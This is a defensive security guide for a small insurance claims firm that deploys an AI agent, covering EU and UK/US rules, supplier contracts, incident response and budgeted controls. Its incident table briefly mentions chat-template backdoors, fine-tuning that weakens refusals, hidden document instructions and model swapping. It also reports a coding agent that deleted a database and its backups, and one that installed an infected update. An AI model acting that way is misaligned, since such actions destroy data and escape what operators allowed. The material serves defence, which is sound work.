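The provider of a high-risk system also needs a written agreement with every company that supplies a model, tool or service for it, setting out the information, access and help the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose AI models aren't. A small company is unlikely to get a signed agreement from the developer of a model it downloaded from a public site. Under the 2026 amendments, breaking this rule can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with the lower limit applying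 to small companies.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due in August 2026, but the amendments postponed them when they took effect on 27 July. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as health insurance pricing and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

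Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026, only one of the planned harmonised standards, on quality management, had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated that month). A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply, but no such standard exists yet for the security duties.

### Breach deadlines that overlap

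The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is a separate EU law on the security of connected hardware and software. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026.

The law generally doesn't cover software that runs remotely and that customers only access, according to the account of the Commission's July guidance in Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The claims assistant is therefore not covered as long as handlers use it in a web browser. If the firm supplied an add-in for the insurers' email program, the law would cover the add-in and any of the firm's server software that the add-in needs to work.

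A manufacturer has to report a vulnerability only when there is reliable evidence that someone is exploiting it. It must also report a severe incident, such as one that puts malicious code on users' machines. This applies to products of any age, including those it no longer supports. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* compares the deadlines with those of other EU laws, including the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers financial companies:

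| Law | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| CRA | The manufacturer | Early warning in 24 hours; full notification in 72; final report 14 days after a fix is available, or within a month for an incident |
| DORA | The insurer, for a major IT incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware; further reports within 72 hours and a month |
| GDPR | The controller, for a personal data breach | 72 hours |

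Under the CRA, a company is considered aware once an initial assessment gives it reasonable certainty. A firm of 60 people should name one person to make that assessment and a deputy to cover holidays. A company that misses a CRA deadline can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Each company's deadline generally starts when that company learns of the breach, so delays add up along the chain. If a host, a reseller and the claims firm each take 72 hours to pass on the news, the insurer learns of the breach nine days after the host did. At 24 hours each, it takes three days.

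### Voluntary codes in the UK and the United States

The UK government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover matters such as tracking assets, securing the supply chain and disposing of models and data. The code classes anyone who adapts a model as a developer, regardless of how much computing power they use, so it gives the claims firm more responsibility than the EU's rules on models do. It also calls for a log of changes to system prompts.

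ETSI, a European standards organisation, issued a technical specification on the same subject, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI (2026) then announced a full European standard, EN 304 223, in January. The industry body techUK notes in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that the standard builds on the UK code. It is also voluntary, and it isn't a harmonised standard, so following it gives no presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

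In the United States, no general federal law sets security rules for companies that build on AI models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and a voluntary supplement on generative AI in 2024. In December 2025, NIST also issued a preliminary draft of a profile on cybersecurity and AI, so a contract that cites the profile should name the exact version.

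American companies still have binding duties under older laws. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents its security. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data, and a supplier usually has to tell the company that owns the data. New York's financial regulator requires the insurers it licenses to report many cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours and to check their suppliers' security.

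A voluntary code becomes binding if a firm promises in a contract to follow it. If an insurer asks for compliance with EN 304 223 or the NIST framework, the firm should list the specific controls it will maintain, because a general promise is hard to keep and the insurer can easily dispute whether the firm has kept it.

### What upstream developers can enforce

Developers of frontier models typically forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs, sharing keys or reselling access without permission. They also hold an integrator responsible for what its users do. A reseller normally passes these terms on to its customers.

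The developer can enforce its terms quickly, because every request goes through its servers or those of a host it has authorised. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms. The claims firm could lose its agent the same way if a thief misused its key or one handler kept asking for forbidden material. The firm should ask the reseller for warning before a suspension and a named person to appeal to. Some developers also accept an anonymous user identifier with each request, which lets them block one user instead of the whole account.

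For open models, the developer's terms are in the licence. Some licences, such as Apache 2.0, put almost no limits on how people use the model. The licence for Meta's Llama 3.1 forbids a list of harmful uses and requires anyone who breaks its terms to stop using the model and delete it. Meta can sue a company that refuses, but it can't see who has copies of the model or switch them off. A thief who never accepted the licence hasn't broken a contract, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights.

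Mistral faced this problem in January 2024, when an employee of an early-access customer leaked the weights of the model known as Miqu-70B. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and suggested, on the page hosting the file, that the uploader might credit the company.

### Contract terms that matter

A small firm can seldom rewrite a large host's contract, but it can compare hosts' standard terms before choosing one.

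| Term | What to look for | What can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A first warning within 24 hours of a suspected breach, then regular updates | A deadline that starts only when the host has "confirmed" the breach |
| Deletion | Adapters, merged models, checkpoints, datasets and logs gone within 30 days, and from backups within 90 | Exceptions for security logs |
| Subcontractors | A current list; 30 days' notice of changes; a right to leave; the same duties for each | A router's right to add hosts at any time |
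| Audit | A yearly independent security report; access logs for the firm's own files; the investigators' findings after a breach | A ban on testing the service |
| Reuse of data | Use only to provide the service | Permission to use data for "improvement" or "security" |

The notice clause should cover suspected breaches and require updates, since Fireworks did not confirm that the intruder had reached models until a month after its first bulletin. The early warning can be short, because the claims firm mainly needs to know which of its files and keys to treat as exposed.

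Court orders override deletion clauses. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect business customers with zero data retention, because it had no logs of theirs to preserve. A deletion certificate doesn't show that the files are gone, because it is only a statement by the host, but it gives the firm grounds for a claim if the statement turns out to be false.

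The firm is unlikely to send its own auditors to a data centre, and an independent report usually covers general security, not whether the host runs the right model. Permission to send canary prompts and compare the replies with those from a trusted copy of the model is more useful to a company this size. Limits on reuse should explicitly cover security monitoring, since MiniMax said its monitoring was what opened links from customers' prompts.

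The firm's promises to insurers have to match what its suppliers promise the firm. If it agrees to delete everything within 30 days but its host keeps backups for 90, it can't keep that promise. DORA requires EU insurers' contracts with IT suppliers to cover matters such as security and help with incidents, so the firm will see similar clauses when it supplies them.

Liability limits may matter more than any of these terms. Many standard contracts cap a supplier's liability at 12 months' fees. If the claims firm pays its host $2,000 a month, it could recover at most $24,000 under such a cap, but it estimated the privacy loss from a stolen adapter at up to $600,000. The firm can ask for a higher cap for data breaches or buy insurance, but it should check that the policy covers a breach at a supplier.

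### Responding to a changed prompt or a stolen adapter

The response follows the same order in both cases, but several steps achieve much less when the thief has a copy of the weights.

| Step | Changed prompt | Stolen adapter | What it can't do about the thief's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain | Block the account that made the change; suspend payments and emails | Block the account or key the thief used | Stop the copy from running |
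| Rotate credentials | Replace developers' logins and the release job's keys | Replace keys to the host, storage and backups | Lock a file that the thief has already decrypted |
| Restore a verified version | Release the last approved prompt | Compare the adapter's hash and signature with the record; replace it if they differ | Change or update the copy |
| Test behaviour | Run the 40 fixed claims | Run the safety tests; try to extract planted claimants | Show what the thief does with it |
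| Notify | Tell insurers which claims to check | Tell insurers whose data may be exposed | Make the data private again |
| Seek takedown | Only if someone has published the prompt | Ask sites to remove the file | Remove private copies |

Before changing anything, an engineer should save the logs, the altered files and a snapshot of the affected machine, as long as this takes minutes, not hours. Restoring the old prompt first could destroy the only evidence of who changed it. The firm has to remove the intruder before it replaces credentials, because someone who controls the machine can read the new ones. Notices come fifth in the table, but legal deadlines may already be running, so one person should start drafting them during containment.

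The firm can restore **a changed prompt** within an hour, but it still has to find the claims the change affected. The gateway's log shows which claims the agent handled under the altered version. At 600 claims a day, a change that went unnoticed for 20 working days would leave 12,000 claims to check, which would take 1,000 hours at five minutes each. The added text can narrow the search, since a line about one garage mainly affects that garage's invoices. The insurers then have to try to recover any false payments. A changed prompt can also be a personal data breach under the GDPR, which covers unauthorised alteration as well as disclosure.

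**A stolen adapter** may or may not give the thief personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Whether it is anonymous depends partly on how likely someone is to extract the data. The firm's extraction tests on planted claimants can therefore help it decide, with the insurers, whether to notify 600 people, all 30,000 or none. If the results aren't ready in time, it should notify the insurers anyway and send the details later.

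The firm can't recall the stolen adapter, but it can make the copy less useful to a fraudster who practises false claims on it. If the firm trains a new adapter on different examples and moves the decision on liability into a separate check, a false claim that fools the copy will be less likely to fool the live product. The new adapter would cost about $8,000 in engineers' time. Replacing the adapter won't protect the claimants whose details are in the stolen one.

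The firm should rehearse both cases, as the law firm MoFo advises companies that fine-tune models to do. A two-hour tabletop exercise would show whether anyone knows how to reach the host's security team at night or can suspend payments without the engineer who built the agent.

If the adapter appears on a public site, it is worth sending a takedown request with the file's address and hash and the firm's dated proof of ownership. Under US copyright law, the uploader can object, and the site can then restore the file after 10 to 14 working days unless the owner sues. The firm can also rely on trade-secret law, but it should act quickly because information that stays public soon stops being a trade secret.

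Even a fast response may not contain a leak. Meta released its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights as a torrent, which lets users download a file directly from one another. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that offered copies or tools for downloading them, but people kept sharing the weights.

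## Choose a minimum set of controls

Using every control that could protect the claims firm's models, prompts and agent would take several people, and the firm has nobody who works full time on security. We assume it can spare one engineer for two days a week over eight weeks (128 hours), and a few hours a week after that. The minimum set of controls has to fit into those hours.

Upkeep is the tighter limit on the controls a small firm can run. A deleted copy stays deleted, and a narrow role mostly stays narrow, even if nobody checks for a year. A log that needs weekly review goes unread when the reviewer is busy with a release. A small firm should prefer controls that work unattended and reserve those that need regular attention for cases where the possible loss is large.

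### How many companies control access to their models

IBM, which sells security products, ran the main survey with the Ponemon Institute, a research company. It covered 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that only 40% used access controls on AI models and data. About one in five had a breach involving an AI model or application, and 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls. IBM (2025) put the last two figures at 13% and 97%.

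The 92% is less striking when compared with the figure for companies that had no AI breach. If 60% of the whole sample lacked access controls, and 92% of the fifth with an AI breach lacked them, then the share among the rest was (60 − 0.2 × 92) / 0.8, or 52%. The gap suggests that access controls help. But the two questions may have set different standards, and a company that has just had a breach is more likely to call its controls inadequate. The sample also leaves out every company that had no breach of any kind.

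Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that 53% of the organisations in the same study did not encrypt their sensitive data, and 68% had no governance to manage AI or detect unapproved use of it. Only 38% required the IT department's approval before deploying AI, down from 45% a year earlier.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable survey of how many integrators sign their models or test them after fine-tuning. The nearest evidence is an audit of bills of materials by Erfan and colleagues, which found that few contained a safety-risk assessment. The audit covers model publishers, not integrators, so an insurer has to ask a particular integrator about its practices.

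### What is enough for a small firm

The case for ordinary IT security is that the worst known incidents began with stolen credentials or old software flaws. The Fireworks intruder used the company's own credentials, and CodeWall got into McKinsey's Lilli through a kind of flaw known since the 1990s. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) reports that a researcher found three Sears Home Services databases with no passwords. They held 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings, some of which continued after the call ended.

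Attackers who use AI also look for weak defenses. Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026) describes a small group, or possibly one person, who exploited simple passwords and single-factor logins in dozens of countries. IBM traced many AI-related breaches to compromised connections, vulnerable applications and misconfigured cloud services. It found similar incident rates for open-source models and models from outside vendors.

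These cases show how intruders get in, but not how soon a company would notice what they changed. Ordinary security alerts would not catch a false line in a prompt or fine-tuning that weakened a model's refusals. Most public incidents are ones that someone detected, so they probably understate how often changes go unnoticed. Wharton therefore advises companies to ask after every incident whether anyone altered a model's behaviour.

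IBM's data on breach costs gives some support for separate controls for models. Breaches in which attackers reconstructed training data from a model's answers cost $6.07 million on average, and those involving prompt injection cost $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. But only about 120 organisations in the sample had an AI-related breach, so the first two averages may each be based on a few dozen cases or fewer.

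Confirmed harm from a rewritten prompt is also rare. CodeWall doesn't say that it changed Lilli's prompts, and users noticed the change to Grok within hours. Software teams already apply most of the proposed remedies, such as a second approver and a hash check, to code, so a company that treats its prompts as code has settled much of the disagreement.

What remains depends largely on how long a change would stay hidden. Suppose a control costs *C* in its first year and reduces the loss from an incident from *L*₀ to *L*₁. It pays for itself if the yearly chance of that incident is above

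*p* = *C* / (*L*₀ − *L*₁)

If the claims firm's controls on prompt changes cost $7,800 in the first year, *p* is about 9%, because they reduce the estimated loss from $90,000 to $4,500. That is a high chance for one kind of attack. However, the $90,000 is based on the fraud showing up in the insurers' accounts after 20 working days. The organisations in IBM's study took a mean of 247 days, or about 176 working days, to identify and contain a breach. Over that time the false line would cost 6 × $1,500 × 176 × 0.5 = $792,000, and *p* falls to 1%. A firm therefore needs these controls more if nobody checks its output again than if its customers check the results every month.

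A small firm could instead leave its models, adapters and logs with a specialist host and hold almost nothing itself. A good host has people watching its systems at night, which the claims firm will never have. It's unclear from IBM's figures whether this is safer. Data on companies' own premises featured in 30% of the breaches, more than any other location, but those breaches cost the least, at $4.56 million on average compared with $5.38 million in public clouds. We also can't infer much about risk from each location's share of breaches without knowing how much data companies keep there.

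The objection is that this concentrates risk. Notion and Cursor, for example, traced their breaches to Fireworks. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face, where much of the industry downloads its open models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intrusion reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services, but the company found no evidence of tampering with public models.

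Suppose 1,000 firms run their own models and each has a 5% chance of a breach in a given year. About 50 of them will have one. If all 1,000 move to one host with a 1% chance of a breach, the average falls to 10 firms a year, so each firm is safer. But a breach of the host now affects all 1,000 at once, and an insurer that buys from 20 of them faces 20 breaches in the same week. Attackers also have reason to put much more effort into the host than into any one customer, so its chance of a breach may not stay at 1%.

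If the claims firm moves to a host, it still has to secure its own logins and payment software and keep its promises to insurers. It should let the host run the model but store there only what the host needs to answer requests. The firm should put ordinary security first, then add the few checks on prompts and models that take little upkeep.

### What the published baselines ask of an integrator

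The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) and the ETSI standard built on it come closest to a checklist for integrators. The standard has 49 requirements ("shall") and 23 recommendations ("should"). Most of these apply to the claims firm, because it both adapts a model and operates the system. If each requirement took four hours, all 49 would take 196 hours.

The standard's order of priority doesn't suit a firm of 60 people. It requires AI security training for staff and a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities, but only recommends a log of prompt changes and the ability to restore a known good state. The claims firm should set up the log and the ability to restore first. The standard allows for this, since it lets operators consider the cost of a control when they choose how to treat a risk.

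The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* is easier to start from. It gives scenarios with practical examples and allows other solutions that meet the same provisions. According to the government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* page, the guide's author, John Sotiropoulos, also co-leads OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP's lists name the main risks for language-model applications and agents. They help integrators find threats they have overlooked, but integrators still have to decide which controls to buy and in what order.

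NIST is preparing "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI. The January outline (NIST, 2026) assumes that an organisation has already implemented the nearly 300 controls in NIST's moderate baseline. Few small firms could do so, and NIST has asked for comments on the assumption. The outline covers only predictive AI, such as software that forecasts machine failures. NIST plans to publish volumes on generative AI and agents later and to finish the series in 2027. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, as the project is now called, still listed the January outline as its latest draft.

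Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* concentrates on record-keeping. It advises developers to record where each dataset and pretrained model came from and what they did to it, so that they can find every affected model if a source turns out to be compromised. It also recommends giving each training job access only to the data it needs.

| Baseline | What it takes for granted | What it asks of an integrator | Use to the claims firm |
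|---|---|---|---|
| UK code and ETSI standard | The UK's general software code, which the AI code supplements | An inventory, limited permissions, separate training environments, tests and an incident plan | The best overall checklist, but too long to finish at once |
| NIST's overlays | Nearly 300 general controls | So far, separate identities for each service and a review of how configuration changes affect a model | Small until the volumes on generative AI and agents appear |
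| Google's primer | Access control, network security and patching | Records of data, base models and training steps | A good guide to the adapter's inventory entry |
| OWASP's lists | That the reader will choose the controls | Attention to the main risks | A check for gaps |

The UK, NIST and Google all expect ordinary security to be in place already. None of them says how many hours a control takes, which is what a firm without security staff most needs to know.

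### Three levels of control

The hours and costs below are assumptions, based on $100 an hour for an engineer, $45 for a claims specialist and 50 working weeks a year. Each level includes the controls of the levels below it, and the set-up hours are additional.

| Level | Main controls | Set-up | Upkeep and yearly cost | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | Multifactor login; few copies; limited keys and tools; approved prompt changes; tests of behaviour | 112 hours | 5 hours a week; $19,000 | Opportunists, buyers of stolen keys and most people who hide instructions in documents |
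| Extended | A credential gateway; signed adapters; alerts on file reads; canary prompts; a yearly outside test | 300 hours | 15 hours a week; $88,000 | Professional criminals who make a moderate effort |
| Staffed | Two full-time security staff; confidential hosting; an insider-threat programme; an elite outside attack team | 1,000 hours | Two full-time jobs; $510,000 | Some criminal syndicates and disgruntled engineers |

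Essential defends against the same attackers as RAND's SL1 and includes a few measures from SL2. Extended comes close to SL2, and Staffed meets part of SL3. These comparisons are approximate because RAND's levels cover only theft. None of the three levels keeps an intruder out of the host's own systems, but each reduces what the intruder would find there.

Each year, Essential costs $12,500 for two and a half hours a week of an engineer's time, about $5,600 for the same amount of a specialist's time, and $1,200 for storage and test queries. Extended adds $69,000 a year, plus $30,000 to set up. Even if Extended prevented the entire $600,000 loss from stolen letters, the yearly chance of that theft would have to exceed 16% for the whole package to pay for itself in its first year. The claims firm should stay at Essential and add single items from Extended when a customer asks for them or its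 own estimates change. A company that holds patient records, or whose agent can move money without approval, may well find all of Extended worthwhile.

### Controls matched to incidents and tests

Each line gives the control most likely to have prevented the problem or reduced the damage.

| Incident or test | Control | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks: an intruder took customers' keys from evaluation jobs | A separate key for each job, with a hard spending limit | Essential |
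| Cursor: data shared with Fireworks contained credentials | A scan for secrets before sharing, and an expiry date | Essential |
| Uber: a supplier's valid credentials opened licence images | Only the records a job needs, removed afterwards | Essential |
| Notion: chat transcripts remained at the host | Deletion as soon as a job ends | Essential |
| Sears: three databases had no passwords | An attempt to open each database from outside without logging in | Essential |
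| McKinsey (security test): the application may have been able to rewrite prompts | No write access to prompts for the application | Essential |
| Grok: someone got around the review of prompt changes | An approval rule that also binds administrators | Essential |
| PocketOS: a coding agent deleted the database and its backups | Backups in an account that no agent can access | Essential |
| LiteLLM: a coding agent installed an infected update | Pinned versions and a week's wait | Essential |
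| AgentCore (security test): one default role covered every agent | A narrow role for each agent | Essential |
| Chat templates (experiment): a few added lines created a backdoor | A comparison with the developer's template | Essential |
| Fine-tuning (experiments): harmless data weakened refusals | A safety test before and after | Essential |
| Vertex AI (security test): an outsider could swap a model during upload | A signature check on the machine that loads the model | Extended |
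| Three hosts in Dragos's study: attackers copied prompts on arrival | No credentials in prompts; canaries to detect theft | Essential; Extended |

A competent IT department would be familiar with all of these controls except the template comparison and the safety test, which address attacks shown in experiments rather than known crimes. This is a reason to start with ordinary security. It is weaker evidence that ordinary security is enough, because any list of known crimes would omit changes that attackers made without being noticed.

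### An eight-week plan for the claims firm

The hours are again assumptions, and they include the time of everyone involved.

| Week | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check that the host, reseller, code repository and cloud accounts all require multifactor login; close old accounts; issue separate test and production keys with spending limits | 12 |
| 2 | Write the inventory and a list of all credentials; scan the letters and code for secrets; delete unneeded copies; open a separate project for trying out models | 12 |
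| 3 | Make the payment software require approval and accept only payees the insurer has verified; move backups out of the agent's reach | 16 |
| 4 | Make each tool return only the claim that the handler has open; limit the agent to 1,000 claim files a day | 16 |
| 5 | Take secrets and access rules out of the prompt; require a second approver for the prompt and agent configuration; make both read-only in the live product | 16 |
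| 6 | Add the hash check and the morning test with 40 invented claims | 12 |
| 7 | Run the safety test on the original and tuned models; check the chat template; pin the model's version | 16 |
| 8 | Write a one-page incident plan; ask the host about breach notices and deletion; rehearse cutting it off | 12 |

The total is 112 hours, or $11,200, which leaves 16 of the 128 hours for delays. If the adapter fails its safety test in week 7, repairing and retesting it will probably take all 16.

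The week 4 work is the best value. Once it is done, an intruder who took over the agent's software could collect at most 1,000 files a day. At $20 a file, the loss over 20 working days would be $400,000, down from $1,000,000. The work costs $1,600 and avoids $600,000, so it pays for itself if the yearly chance of such an intrusion is above 0.3%. A credential gateway would reduce the loss further, to $240,000, but at an assumed first-year cost of $18,000, it pays for itself only if that chance is above about 11%. It therefore belongs to the Extended level.

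The week 3 controls require a claims specialist to spend half an hour a day afterwards comparing invoices with payments to new payees, or to payees whose bank details have changed. If this catches false payments within a day, the estimated loss falls from $360,000 to $9,000. The first year costs about $7,200, including the specialist's time, so the controls save more than they cost if the yearly chance of such a loss is above 2%. Checking every payment would take far longer and add little, because a fraudster usually needs the money to go to a new account.

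The rehearsal in week 8 takes four people two hours. David recommends that companies practise cutting off a supplier quickly. Uber cut its data connections on the day its supplier reported the breach, but the intruder had used the credentials two days earlier, so acting quickly only limits further damage. Cursor replaced all the credentials in use across its internal systems and redeployed its production services. To do something similar, the claims firm would need the list from week 2 to be complete and current.

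After the eighth week, the engineer spends the two and a half hours on approvals, failed tests, alerts, access lists and a safety test for each new adapter. If the firm has to drop something in a busy month, it can delay a new adapter and its safety test, but it shouldn't release the adapter untested.

### Measures that give little for their cost

Confidential hosting can be a poor purchase for a small adapter. Suppose it costs the claims firm $20,000 more in the first year, including the engineer's time. If a thief could recover the details of all 30,000 people in the letters, the hosting would be worth its price if the yearly chance of theft were at least about 3%. If the thief could recover the details of only the 600 people who appear repeatedly, the loss would be $12,000, which is less than the protection costs. The firm should run the extraction test with invented claimants, which takes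 perhaps a day, before asking for quotes. Protecting the claim files in live prompts is a separate and possibly better reason to buy confidential hosting.

The firm will learn more from a list of the files and keys it has given the host than from a long questionnaire completed by the host's sales department. Long questionnaires and security certificates are popular because customers ask for them. David argues that neither a SOC 2 report (an auditor's assessment of a company's general controls) nor zero data retention answers the main question of what a supplier holds and what else it can reach. The firm should still turn on zero data retention where it is free.

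Substitute prompts, which make letters worse, and human approval of every tool call also cost the claims firm more than they are worth.

Beyond its purchase price, a machine to run the open model would add $10,000 a year in engineering time if it needed only two hours a week for updates, backups and repairs. That would nearly double the cost of the engineer's upkeep work. The firm would also have to keep almost all its other controls, because the frontier model would still be hosted elsewhere.
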